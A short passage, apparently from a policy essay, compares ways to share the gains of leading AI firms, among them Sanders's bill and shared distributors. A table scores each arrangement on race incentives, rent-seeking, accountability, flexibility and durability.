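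Adding up the scores would be misleading, because someone who thinks an AI race could kill everyone should give the first column, which covers the race, far more weight than the others. Sanders's bill scores well in that column because every large American firm would have to take part, but it scores poorly on durability because a later Congress could change it. The shared private designs would score about as well as the bill in the first column if all the leading firms signed, but antitrust law makes it harder to get them all to sign.

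| Arrangement | Race incentives | Rent-seeking | Accountability | Flexibility | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winning firm's managers choose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Each firm names its own favourite cause in advance | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All firms name equal payments to everyone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Each firm has its own independent panel | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All firms share a distributor that pays half equally and grants the rest through a panel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
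| All firms give 5% in non-voting shares to a shared distributor with a panel | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All firms put 5% of their shares into individual Americans' accounts | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sanders's bill | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
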